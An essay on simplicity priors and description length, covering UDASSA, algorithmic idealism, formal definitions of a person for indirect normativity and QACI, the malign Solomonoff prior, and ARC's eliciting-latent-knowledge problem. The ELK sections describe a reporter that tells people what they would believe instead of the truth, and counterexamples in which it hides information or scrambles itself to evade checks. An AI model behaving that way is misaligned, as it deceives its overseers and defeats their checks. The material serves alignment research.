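In the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed using description length to decide who and where one is likely to be. Hal Finney and Paul Christiano developed the idea, which is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The *universal distribution* gives each string the total weight of the programs that print it, as in the coding theorem. An *observer-moment* is a piece of one observer's experience too short to contain a noticeable change. According to Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, you should expect to be an observer-moment with a high probability under this distribution. He suspects that most of the probability comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer.

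The proposal works even in infinite universes, where no uniform distribution over the observers exists, because self-delimiting addresses have a finite total weight however many observers there are. This may also help with *Boltzmann brains*, which are brains that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, with false memories. In a universe that lasts forever, they could vastly outnumber ordinary people. But they are spread so thinly that they need long addresses, and specifying a typical moment some 10^1,000 years from now takes over 3,300 bits.

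For the same reason, the proposal gives identical people unequal weights. If 1,000 of them are in numbered rooms and the address is the room number, then under the code above, room 1 has 2^15 (about 33,000) times the weight of room 1,000. Another program could give every room a 10-bit address, but room 1 would still have its shorter address under the first program. It is hard to see why someone who wakes up in one of the rooms should bet at those odds that it is room 1 rather than room 1,000. One response is to treat the weights as measuring how much one cares about each person, but caring less about people in high-numbered rooms is no easier to defend.

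In practice no one knows the shortest address, so the verdicts are mostly guesses. For example, whether a simulated person counts for more on a computer with thicker wires depends on the kind of address. If the address is a set of coordinates, a computer two atoms thick has twice as many addresses as one that is a single atom thick, but if it is a program that finds the computer and follows it, the thickness hardly matters. The shortest program also might not consist of a separate world and locator. It might reuse the text of the physics as a coordinate, which would give one arbitrary place a very short address.

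A further objection is that a distribution favouring short descriptions should have led us to expect to be something like a quark, because "the first particle on the list" is a much simpler target in the language of physics than a human being's stream of experience. Finney admits that his principle seems to allow being a table or the number 3, and he limits it to objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. This limit has to come from outside the distribution. The objection is serious for anyone who wants description length alone to predict what kind of thing one is. It doesn't affect the comparison of hypotheses about a given record, because a program that prints a quark's history fails to reproduce the person's answers.

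### Starting from the observer's state

UDASSA also gives weights to separate moments without connecting them. Suppose someone copies you and then copies the copy, so that three people remember being you. Equal weights give the original a share of 1/3, while dividing the weight evenly at each copying gives it 1/2. The distribution does not determine which figure you should use to predict what will happen to you.

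Müller (2018), in *Law without law*, makes that expectation the basic quantity. He describes everything about an observer at one moment, including memories, by a string x, and assumes no external world in which x is located. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b|x) = P(xb)/P(x),

where P is a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor. A future is therefore more likely if it makes the whole string more compressible. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) he applies this to a dying patient who asks whether he will wake up in a planned computer simulation of his brain. A complete physical description of the patient and the computer does not answer the question, because someone will wake up in the simulation and remember being the patient in any case.

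The observer needs no address in this theory, but Müller uses one when he derives the appearance of a world. A computable world W and a pointer that follows one string inside it, such as the state of a brain, together define a distribution μ for that string. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) states that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's chances approach those given by μ as the string grows. Since W and the pointer together form a program for μ, K(μ) is at most the sum of their lengths plus a constant. Each bit that the pointer adds to K(μ) halves the lower bound on the probability.

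The length of a pointer also matters when the theory is applied to other people. A friend is another string in your world, and your world's laws give probabilities for what you will see happen to her. The probabilities for what she herself will experience come from P and might be different. The two sets of probabilities agree closely if her state is much more complex than the distribution that your world and the pointer to her define. McQueen and Müller expect this condition to hold for the conscious beings we normally meet. Where it fails, the theory has the strange consequence that what you see happen to someone need not be what happens to them from their own point of view.

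For Boltzmann brains, the approach compares possible futures instead of counting observers. The next 100 bits of an ordinary life are partly predictable from the observer's memories, while 100 bits of chaotic radiation can hardly be compressed, so the ordinary future is much more likely however many Boltzmann brains exist. McQueen, the critic in this collaboration, objects that an observer's state contains more than conscious experience. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain may already register the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller replies that nearly all such brains have close to the maximum entropy compatible with their state, and so carry almost no information about their surroundings.

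## Simple physics with an address against an explicit model of a person

Christiano warns in *Hazards for formal specifications* that in a deterministic universe with a short description, the best specification of a person may be the universe itself, from which we would learn nothing about the person alone. Whether this happens depends on how many bits the physical hypothesis takes compared with the literal record and with an explicit model of the person.

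*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several programs that could predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning of time. A larger simulation can have simpler initial conditions, because the early universe is easier to describe than the present state of the Earth, but the person is harder to find in it. The essay tentatively concludes that simulating the universe may give the shortest program overall, even though the instruction to "pick out the typing" is likely to be very complicated.

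### How long is a model of a brain?

A detailed model of a person could list the synapses in their brain, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates that such a list needs between 0.21 and 28.98 petabytes, or 1.7 × 10^15 to 2.3 × 10^17 bits. The range is wide because published counts of neurons and synapses differ so much. In this estimate, each synapse takes 14 bytes, or 112 bits, to record which two neurons it joins and at which of their terminals. A more compact list could group the synapses by sending neuron and name only the receiving one, which takes about 37 bits per synapse. For the textbook figure of about 10^14 synapses, that is 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

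The strength of each connection takes additional bits. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two or more contacts with the same branch of another neuron. Those contacts have had the same history of activity, so the difference in their sizes indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits in the size of a dendritic spine, the small bump that receives the signal at many synapses, and cites earlier estimates of 2.7 to 4.7 bits. At 2 to 5 bits each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses take 2 to 5 × 10^14 bits.

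All these figures are upper bounds, since they measure the lengths of lists and not of the shortest programs that print them. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which take about 6 billion bits, so it cannot contain the whole wiring diagram. Growth, experience and chance determine the rest. A shorter model might describe the rules of growth and list only the details that affect the person's answers, but nobody knows how long that model would be.

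A table of all a person's answers would be much longer than any of these lists. *The Limits of Phenomenology* (2013) puts a table of one person's responses to every possible sentence at about 10^60 bits, and a complete physical description of a human being at no more than about 10^31 bits. The latter is the entropy of the same matter at the same volume and temperature, which is the most information physics allows about it. The responses therefore cannot all be independent, and some model must be much shorter than the table. The argument doesn't determine how much shorter, and 10^31 bits would include the motion of every water molecule in the body.

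### Short records favour the literal record

For 1,000 answers, the literal record takes about 1,021 bits. Even the lower of Hutter's estimates for the laws of physics is 16,000 bits, so the record is about 15,000 bits shorter than the physical hypothesis before we count the address or decoder. A model of the brain would also take far more bits than the record.

The record of a whole life is longer, but still short compared with a brain. Zheng and Meister surveyed many kinds of human behaviour and found that people produce information at roughly 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure using typing, where the rate depends on how fast people type and how unpredictable the characters are. Pressing a different key changes the text, so it counts as information. Over 80 years, or 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, 10 bits per second comes to 2.5 × 10^10 bits. *Where Should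 Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers contest the 10-bit figure, and gives about 39 bits per second for speech. At that rate, a lifetime still takes less than 10^11 bits.

Listing everything a person ever does therefore takes less than a thousandth of the 2 × 10^14 bits needed for the strengths of their synapses. At 10 bits per second, a record of their behaviour would take about 600,000 years to reach that size. Even if there were no physical hypotheses, a simplicity prior would never favour a synapse-by-synapse model over a rougher, shorter one on the basis of one person's outward behaviour. Recordings from inside the brain could contain far more data, and at a billion bits per second they would exceed the size of the synapse description in under three days. They would justify a longer model only to the extent that the model predicted them.

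### Chance and the decoder

Let D be the length of the decoder and h the number of bits needed for chance events in the history of the world. If f is the probability that the physics produces the record at the chosen address, h is −log f. The three hypotheses then have roughly these lengths:

| Hypothesis | 1,000 answers | A lifetime of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Literal record | 1,021 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
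| Physics, address and decoder | 16,000 to 160,000, plus a few hundred, plus D + h | the same, with a larger h |
| List of synapses | over 10^15 | over 10^15 |

The "few hundred" bits are for the address. Lengthening the address from 400 to 800 bits lowers the weight of the physical hypothesis by a factor of 2^400. That is enough to decide a comparison with another physical hypothesis of similar length, but it doesn't change the outcome against a list of 10^15 bits. The decoder could also be very long without making the physical hypothesis lose to the list. A program of a million lines, at 40 characters per line, takes about 3 × 10^8 bits, less than a millionth of the length of the list.

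If the universe is deterministic and starts from a simple state, as Christiano supposes, h is zero. The physical hypothesis then takes between about 16,000 and 160,000 bits plus D, however long the record is. With a decoder of 50,000 bits, it would become shorter than the literal record after between 70,000 and 210,000 answers, and it would be far shorter than the list of synapses. The brain's wiring is highly compressible in such a universe, since a program could run the physics, find the brain and print its synapses.

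Chance makes the comparison closer. Let w stand for the facts about the person that determine their answers, up to some remaining noise, and let x be the record. The physics can produce x by first producing a person described by w, so

h ≤ −log P(w) − log P(x|w),

where P gives probabilities under the physics at the chosen address. An explicit model must also describe w. If w consists of accidents that could have turned out in many other ways, then for a typical w no description is much shorter than −log P(w) bits, apart from the bits needed to describe the physics. The explicit model cannot avoid these bits and the physical hypothesis can't either, so they largely cancel.

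For example, suppose the shortest explicit model of the person takes 10^9 bits, of which 90 per cent encode accidents of evolution, upbringing and genetic inheritance. If the record is rich enough to reveal all these accidents, the physical hypothesis also needs about 9 × 10^8 bits for them, as noise or as part of the address. It saves only the remaining 10^8 bits, which describe features that the laws of nature make likely. It is therefore shorter than the explicit model if the physics, the decoder and the rest of the address together take fewer than 10^8 bits.

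The outcome depends on how much of human psychology follows from the laws of physics, and nobody can calculate that. If there are strong reasons to expect memory or planning in any intelligent animal, they favour the physical hypothesis, because an explicit model has to specify these features. Accidents of evolution don't favour either hypothesis.

The explicit model is also at a disadvantage if the data contain only the 1,000 answers. It needs the questions as input, so it has to store them, which takes 300,000 bits at 300 bits per question. The simulated world already contains someone asking the questions, so the physics hypothesis doesn't have to store them separately. The disadvantage disappears if every hypothesis receives the questions as input.

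### Two descriptions of one function

Let F again be the person's question-and-answer function. If a physical program could accept new questions and always gave the person's answer, it would compute F just as an explicit model does. The shortest program for F is no longer than either of them:

K(F) ≤ min(L(physical program), L(explicit model)).

Physics with an address is itself a program for the person's answers, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. It can only be shorter than programs of a particular form, such as those that list the synapses. Someone who wanted only the right answers would have no reason to care which form was shortest.

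The form matters because the physical program that competes for the record does not compute F. It has no place to put a question.

### What it costs to insert a new question

Suppose the person answered questions on a computer. To obtain their answer to a new question q, the physical program would need to do the following:

1. Stop the simulation just before the person reads a question.
2. Find the memory cells that hold the text of that question.
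3. Replace their contents with q.
4. Resume the simulation, wait for the answer and decode it.

The program already contains the address of the answers, so it can locate the question relative to that address. Specifying a point to the nearest millimetre within a cube 10 metres wide takes about 40 bits, and specifying a moment to the nearest millisecond within a given minute takes about 16. The program also needs an encoder that turns text into voltages. If the decoder reads text from similar memory cells, reversing it may take few additional bits. If the person answers aloud, writing the question and reading the answer are unrelated tasks, so the program must describe the encoder from scratch.

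Suppose a program needs 1,000 additional bits in total to accept a new question. That is few compared with the bits that describe the physics, but the program starts with 2^1000 times less weight than a program that cannot accept one. The ability to accept new questions does not improve the prediction of any recorded answer, so recording more answers does not change the ratio. A rule that chooses the shortest program for the record will therefore choose the one that cannot take new questions.

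A different experiment could reverse this. Suppose tosses of a truly random coin choose each question, and every hypothesis receives the question as free input. A physical program that ignores the input has to predict each answer without knowing the question, which takes one bit per answer if half the possible answers are yes. A program that inserts the question and predicts each answer with 90 per cent reliability needs about 0.47 bits per answer. It saves about 0.53 bits per question, so the savings offset an E of 1,000 bits after about 1,900 questions.

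This works only if the physical program cannot predict the coin. In a deterministic universe with a short description, the program computes every toss and therefore the question too, so the experiment fails in the universe Christiano describes.

With quantum randomness, the program may not need to alter the simulated world. If a quantum device chooses a 300-bit question uniformly at random, each possible question comes up in some branch of the universe. A program can take a question q as input, look only at the branches where the device produced q, and read the person's answer there. The program still has to specify where the device displays its result. For questions the device could never have produced, the program would still have to alter the world.

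### Defining values by what a person would conclude

Some proposals for specifying the goals of AI systems depend directly on a formal definition of a person. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses indirect normativity, an alternative to writing down an AI's values explicitly. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying those values in terms of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

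Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise definition. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the definition as a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the simulated person finally chooses. The definition is precise even if nobody runs the simulation, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number that nobody can compute exactly. The hope is that the AI could reason approximately about the result.

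The simulated environment consists entirely of inputs the person never received. The brain model is meant to be the shortest program that reproduces a record of the person's behaviour. If that program is physics with an address, it has no place to insert the new inputs, even for the first day of the simulated centuries. The definition needs either a record that forces the program to use its inputs or an explicit rule for inserting new ones.

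Measuring the person more accurately may help with a different worry, that a slightly wrong model of a brain would behave very differently from the original. A good record rules out errors with large effects on behaviour, because they are easy to detect. But even a good record can't rule out a program that reproduces all the recorded behaviour and cannot take new input.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that building the model involves ethical choices that look like technical ones. For example, people are less charitable when hungry, but the capacity to be hungry may also be part of what makes them sympathetic to others. Leaving hunger out of the model would therefore be an ethical decision. Choosing the model by description length would not settle the ethical question, because it would include or omit hunger depending on whether hunger helps to predict the record. Christiano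 claimed only that his definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not regard it as an adequate solution to controlling AI.

*25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* presents a proposal that assumes a complete low-level causal model of the world and the brains in it. The proposal searches for a decision algorithm that best compresses a brain's behaviour, has the same structure as the brain's causal processes, and satisfies charity, a philosophers' term for interpreting someone as reasonable where possible. The condition on causal structure is essential because, once the model of the world is given, specifying the recorded behaviour takes only an address and a decoder. A rule based on compression alone would therefore select a pointer to the behaviour over a description of the algorithm behind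 it.

### Locating a file and replacing it

The formalization of QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", by Leake and Persson makes the physical hypothesis the intended one. It locates a computer file containing a question, replaces the question with another of the same length, and looks in the future of the altered world for a file containing the answer. Someone in that world reads the new question, works on it for some time and writes the answer, but the formalization never describes a person. An AI then uses these answers to score its possible actions.

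The definition starts from a distribution over possible universes that favours simple ones. To locate a file, it samples two programs, also favouring simple ones. The first splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second combines a file with everything else to produce a world. Giving the second program a different file changes only the file in that world, which is the insertion step that a recorded history lacks. "Everything else" can be as large as necessary because the first program computes it from the simulated world, so it takes no bits to specify.

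Leake and Persson also add a rule that prevents the same decoder from being counted several times. The definition locates four files, and reading any of them may require a long physical description of how a laptop's memory works. The four searches can share one piece of information, and its bits count only once. If the description of the memory takes 5,000 bits and each file needs another 100 bits for the date and the memory range, sharing the description reduces the total for the four searches from 20,400 bits to 5,400.

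The files have to be long. A false pair of programs could "find" a file in a rock by storing the file in the decoder. If genuinely locating the file takes 5,400 bits, a file with a complexity of 1,000 bits takes fewer bits to store than to locate. Leake and Persson use two very large files, called observations, to establish which universe and which part of its history the definition refers to. They suggest including a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and a language model. Storing those in a decoder would take billions of bits, so the genuine method should take far fewer. The question file needs to be complex enough for the same reason.

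The observations also narrow down the chance events that lead up to the question, because any history in which those files exist must already have produced the people and events they describe. The definition can then average over the chance events that leave no trace in the files.

Some of the other rules deal with edits that have unwanted effects or answers that nobody in the intended world wrote. The definition gives more weight to a pair of programs if the altered world shares most of its past with the original one. It identifies an answer by a long signature that the people answering the question are supposed to compute, using a method that requires too much computation for the AI. Among the moments when a given pair of programs would work, it selects those closest in time, in case someone later copies the file to capture the search. Leake and Persson assume that suitable functions exist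 for several of these tasks but don't construct them, so nobody can yet count the bits.

### When inhabitants write the output

The discussion so far has assumed that nothing in the simulated universe tries to influence what a program reads from it. *Hazards for formal specifications* considers the case where something does. An agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person whose behaviour we are recording. It could control the result of the experiment by altering the person's surroundings without the person noticing.

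Christiano later developed a more general argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out in detail. It concerns programs that run a different universe, one whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours:

1. A short program runs a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. The beings work out the laws of their universe and which places in it a short program would read as its output.
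3. They simulate other universes, including ours, and write correct predictions at such a place.
4. After the predictions have earned their trust, the beings write something else at a moment when people will act on it.

The essay estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a simple rule. In the most favourable programming language, the rule takes six bytes of code, which contain about four bytes of information. The essay adds eight bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 box and two for an instruction such as "read this cell at regular intervals", then rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. It gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. A ten-cell pattern is known to grow forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8 × 8 box leads to intelligent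 life.

Even if the estimate is right, the hypothesis does not replace 160,000 bits of physics with 128, because the beings do not know in advance which universe contains the record. They have to guess our laws and accidents of history much as an ordinary predictor does. If they write predictions for many possible universes, only a small share p of their output matches ours, and the hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by log(1/p).

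The beings can concentrate on the cases they care about. The essay's guesses are that only one universe in a million to a billion uses a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest saves them about 30 to 40 bits, far less than the 128 bits for their universe. But they may also save most of the address. Suppose they spread their predictions evenly over 2^40 important decisions in a universe like ours. Reaching one of them takes 40 bits, whereas the coordinates of a cubic metre and a second take 326. A search rule could skip the unimportant places too, but it would have to define "important decision" in terms of particles, while the beings already understand the idea, so the program needs no bits for it. On these figures, which are all guesses, the beings need fewer bits overall.

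The program can be right for a million steps and then wrong without containing an instruction to switch, so the switch adds nothing to its length. It describes only the beings' universe and where to read it, and the beings change their behaviour for their own reasons.

A more serious objection is that the beings may not be able to control the simplest output channel. The simplest way to read the Game of Life may be to sample a cell from the first step, long before anyone exists to control it. In our universe, the simplest location to specify is probably too far away for us ever to reach. The beings may also be unable to set a cell to any value at every step. If so, they have to use a channel that takes more bits to describe, and their hypothesis loses weight.

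Christiano replies that the program we want has the same problem. A program that predicts someone's typing must also ignore nearly everything in its universe and begin at a particular late moment. The beings' channel only has to be simple compared with those of other programs that predict equally well. Specifying a late start need not take many bits either, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. If the beings can't control one channel, they can look for the simplest one they can control, or use several at once.

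The reply shows that awkward channels do not put the beings at a particular disadvantage, but it does not show that using theirs takes fewer bits overall. It does so only if the bits saved on finding the person and decoding the answers exceed the bits needed to specify the beings' universe and its channel. The beings' efforts could also cancel out if those in different universes wanted different outcomes. The essay's answer is that a single simple universe may have most of the weight, and that different beings may care about different decisions.

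The time rule in QACI doesn't remove this possibility. The rule chooses the moment closest in time, which helps against someone who copies a file later in the same universe. But the choice between two universes that both contain the file depends mainly on how simple each universe is and how simply a program can locate the file in it.

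## Pointing at recorded answers instead of describing the agent behind them

When two hypotheses share a generator, its length cancels, so only their locators and decoders matter to the comparison. A difference of a few thousand bits in those parts then determines which hypothesis is favored, even if the generator takes a trillion bits. This happens when a trained AI system already predicts the world and someone wants it to answer questions. It also happens when someone already knows everything a person would do and wants to infer the person's goals.

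### Honest answers and predicted answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on examples they have labelled.

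Two different reporters can match these labels. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences about the room into an answer. A *human simulator*, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, translates only the observations and infers the rest as a human would. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares the lengths in bits of an honest translation f⁺ and a routine f⁻ that looks up what a human would say, each combined with the world model W. The total lengths are K(W) + K(f⁺|W) and K(W) + K(f⁻|W), so K(W) cancels. The routine f⁻ can treat a question as a string of characters and search the model's conclusions for a statement of the form "the human answers a to question q". The translation f⁺ has to connect the question's words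 with the model's internal concepts, which probably takes more bits.

Suppose W takes a trillion bits, f⁺ takes 10,000 and f⁻ takes 1,000. The human simulator then has 2^9000 times the weight of the direct translator.

These numbers are illustrative, and the gap may be much smaller. The world model W already contains people who speak the language, so f⁺ might reuse their knowledge of the language. *Answering questions honestly* calls it very plausible that this would close the gap, but describes two cases where it would not. If W models people neuron by neuron, extracting their language may be difficult. If W contains an explicit model of human reasoning, including its errors, the simplest way to reuse that model copies the errors too, and the result behaves like f⁻.

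### Better labels

The human simulator would have to store an exception for each correct label on a question that people get wrong, which would make it longer. In a set of a million questions, a list of 760 exceptions takes about 12 bits per entry, or roughly 9,000 bits in total. With the lengths above, that is about the point where the simulator would stop being shorter than the direct translator. Wrong labels lengthen the direct translator instead, because it has to store an exception wherever the labellers were mistaken.

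Someone has to produce the correct labels, however, and a reporter can learn to predict whatever process produces them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers three increasingly ambitious processes:

1. A human operator tampers with the vault in a way that would fool other people, then labels the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, an observer may think of three and miss the one that the operator used. A reporter that predicts this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that checks everything a human could think of gets it right, but still misses tampering that no human would understand.
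2. AI assistants help people learn more about the world before they label anything. The reporter can then predict these better-informed people. Training may still give the predictor knowledge that the assistants could not explain to anyone without far more computation.
3. People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may have no component that corresponds to a diamond, so people would not know how to answer questions about diamonds with it.

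The report finds these counterexamples by a deliberately strict method. One side proposes a training strategy, and the other wins by describing any plausible case where the strategy fails. The counterexamples therefore show that the strategies are not guaranteed to work in the worst case, but not how often a real system would become a human simulator.

### Counting the language only once

Christiano has proposed a prior that would remove the human simulator's advantage. The system has two outputs, one for the honest answer and one for the predicted human answer, and the prior generates its contents in two stages:

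1. Specify both f⁺ and f⁻ and half of the world model, leaving out how the people in it use language. With the numbers above, this takes 500 billion bits plus 11,000.
2. Fill in the other half at random, over and over, until the two outputs agree on every question in a trusted set.

Suppose only one in 2^10,000 ways of filling in the people makes them use language correctly. Requiring the outputs to agree then removes 10,000 bits from the second stage. The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the human simulator alone. In effect, the 10,000 bits of f⁺ also specify how the people talk, so the prior counts them only once. Since the two reporters now need the same number of bits, some further step has to select the direct translator.

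*Answering questions honestly* describes several ways for a rival program to exploit the scheme. A rival can replace the agreement test with a different one, such as checking whether the first part of each recorded input predicts the rest. The second stage then finds much of the world model by trial and error, which saves the rival far more than 10,000 bits.

Testing agreement on all possible inputs, not only the recorded ones, should prevent this. But nobody can answer every possible question correctly, so the test has to skip questions that the person in the model could not understand. If that person has a rock for a brain, they understand nothing, so the test skips every question and they pass. Such a person takes very few bits to describe, so passing is no longer rare and the condition saves almost no bits. *Answering questions honestly* calls this problem "basically fatal" to the version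 that tests all inputs. Restricting the test to basic facts might fix this, if someone can define those facts without referring to the human model.

### A simple physics with very many parts

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the room, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces the same video. ARC therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one.

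Storing a full copy of a trillion-bit predictor for this check would take far more than 9,000 bits, but some predictors are very short. The rule of Conway's Game of Life fits in a few bytes, yet running it on a million-cell grid for a million steps produces a trillion cell states. If the predictor simulates such a world from a simple starting pattern, the reporter can store a copy of it in few bits. The direct translator gains much less from the short rule, because it still has to define a diamond in terms of live and dead cells.

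If the penalty depends on the smallest predictor a reporter works with, the reporter can avoid it by refusing to work with any smaller one. Even when the predictor is complicated, the reporter may need to check only its size, and a size of one trillion takes at most about 40 bits to write.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an early attempt at this case, starts from the concern that the simplest program translates its own model into the human's model before answering. ARC later took a different approach, looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output. Its worked example identifies gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life grid. This could help because two reporters can give the same answer for different reasons, and the labels don't show the difference.

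### Other remedies

ARC also offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives counterexamples, including these:

| Proposed remedy | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among worlds that a human would consider possible |
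| Reject reporters that could help to predict human behaviour | The reporter contains a scrambled human simulator that is hard to adapt to other tasks |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with its own task | The reporter hides information in answers to questions that observations do not settle |
| Require similar internal states to give similar answers | The predictor stores facts as sentences, and adding "not" is a small change to a sentence |
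| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter may read | A smaller part may determine what a human will believe than what is true |

These evasions add bits to the human simulator, so they succeed under a simplicity prior only if they add fewer bits than the simulator originally saved over the direct translator. For example, if the simulator was 9,000 bits shorter and scrambling adds 2,000, the scrambled simulator is still 7,000 bits shorter. ARC awarded prizes to proposals whose counterexamples needed a further pessimistic assumption. For instance, a reporter can hide information from a system that checks for consistency only if it has an efficient way to encode messages in its choice of a believable world.

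The last remedy also depends on how the predictor stores facts. In the Game of Life, the cells in one region may be enough to answer a question about that region. But a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language might store the same fact in a different place each time, so a reporter that can only read fixed places could not find it.

### Planners and rewards

Someone could predict a person's actions perfectly and still not know what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer knows the person's complete *policy* π, which gives an action for every situation. The observer wants to split π into a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the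 person's biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

Suppose the person is trying to eat less sugar but buys chocolate whenever a shop displays it near the till. A sensible pair might combine a wish to be healthy with a planner that has trouble resisting temptation. Three other pairs fit the same behaviour:

- An indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always zero. The person wants nothing.
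- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person wanted to buy the chocolate every time and never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do.

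Mindermann and Armstrong prove that all three pairs are nearly as short as any pair can be:

1. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that fits the person.
2. Run p on R to obtain π.
3. Insert π into a short template for one of the three wrong pairs.

The second and third steps take a fixed number of bits, c, so each wrong pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. In any language where basic operations have short programs, c is small. A greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares rewards.

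We can also reverse the sign of the sensible pair's reward function and make its planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same and the length changes by at most c. Under the new pair, the person wants to be unhealthy but is bad at pursuing that goal. An AI that adopted the reversed reward as its goal would work against the person.

Under a simplicity prior, however, pairs "within c bits" can still differ greatly in weight. If c is 20 and the sensible pair is 20 bits shorter than the others, it has about a million times the weight of each. The argument that simplicity selects a wrong pair therefore works only if the sensible pair is substantially longer, which Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture. The reversed pair is harder to exclude by length, because "seek the highest reward" and "seek the lowest cost" take about the same number of bits.

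Mindermann and Armstrong give three kinds of evidence for the conjecture. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about which behaviour is rational vary across cultures, and even one person's judgements change with the order of the questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

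### Could the true pair be the shortest route to the behaviour?

A natural reply is that people behave as they do because of their goals and how they pursue them, so the shortest description of π might be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward. If so, each of the three wrong pairs would be longer than the sensible pair, because each contains π and would therefore consist of the sensible pair plus a template. The intricacy of human biases doesn't undermine this reply, since π is intricate too. The reply depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest other description of π.

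Critics add that the same argument would imply that simplicity cannot help to find the laws of physics, which few people believe. A physical theory has laws and initial conditions, which together produce the history of the world. Someone could instead pair arbitrary initial conditions with a "law" that ignores them and outputs the whole history.

People also seem to use simplicity when they judge motives. If someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, publicly, and to ineffective charities, a wish to appear generous explains this more simply than real concern combined with a series of excuses.

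Armstrong answers with an analogy to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, unrelated one, the second file must be larger. The sensible pair likewise produces π and also a *bias function* b, which gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation. Up to a constant,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b).

The three wrong pairs need almost no bits for b, because each assigns the same degree of error to every situation. The sensible pair is therefore longer by about K(b|π), the number of bits needed to describe the mistakes once the behaviour is known.

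The disagreement is about whether a short program can compute the person's mistakes from a complete account of their behaviour. Armstrong accepts that such a program might exist but treats the failure to find one as evidence that none does. His critics respond that he has assumed what he needed to show. They are right that the inequality alone does not imply that K(b|π) is large.

The comparison with simple physics gives a separate reason to doubt the critics' hypothesis. If the shortest description of π is a physical world with an address and a way to insert new situations, that description does not contain the planner and reward as separate parts. A future theory of the brain might also have many parts, with no agreement about which represent goals and which represent errors.

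An observer could exclude the three wrong pairs by name in about two bits, but slightly altered versions would take their place. Armstrong argues that adding enough information to exclude all of these would amount to defining the sensible pair by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply.

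### A goal as long as the behaviour

Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directedness that adds an assumption of this kind, namely that an agent pursues its goal more successfully than simpler programs do. It starts from a policy π, a utility function U that represents a possible goal, and a prior ζ that represents the agent's possible beliefs. The policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some U and ζ exist for which every policy π′ that expects at least as much utility as π satisfies

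K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs depart from it. The score is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent, minus the bits for the goal and the beliefs. If that policy takes 5,000 bits, the goal takes 200, and the beliefs take 300, the score is 4,500.

All three of Mindermann and Armstrong's wrong pairs score low on this measure. A utility function that rewards exactly what π does is about as long as π, and π itself is one of the policies that do well, so nothing remains after the subtraction. With zero reward, every policy does equally well, including a very short one that never acts. If the person hates everything they do, every policy does at least as well as π, so the score again depends on the shortest policy. The reversed version of the sensible pair also scores low if the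 person is reasonably competent, because many short policies would achieve the reversed goal better.

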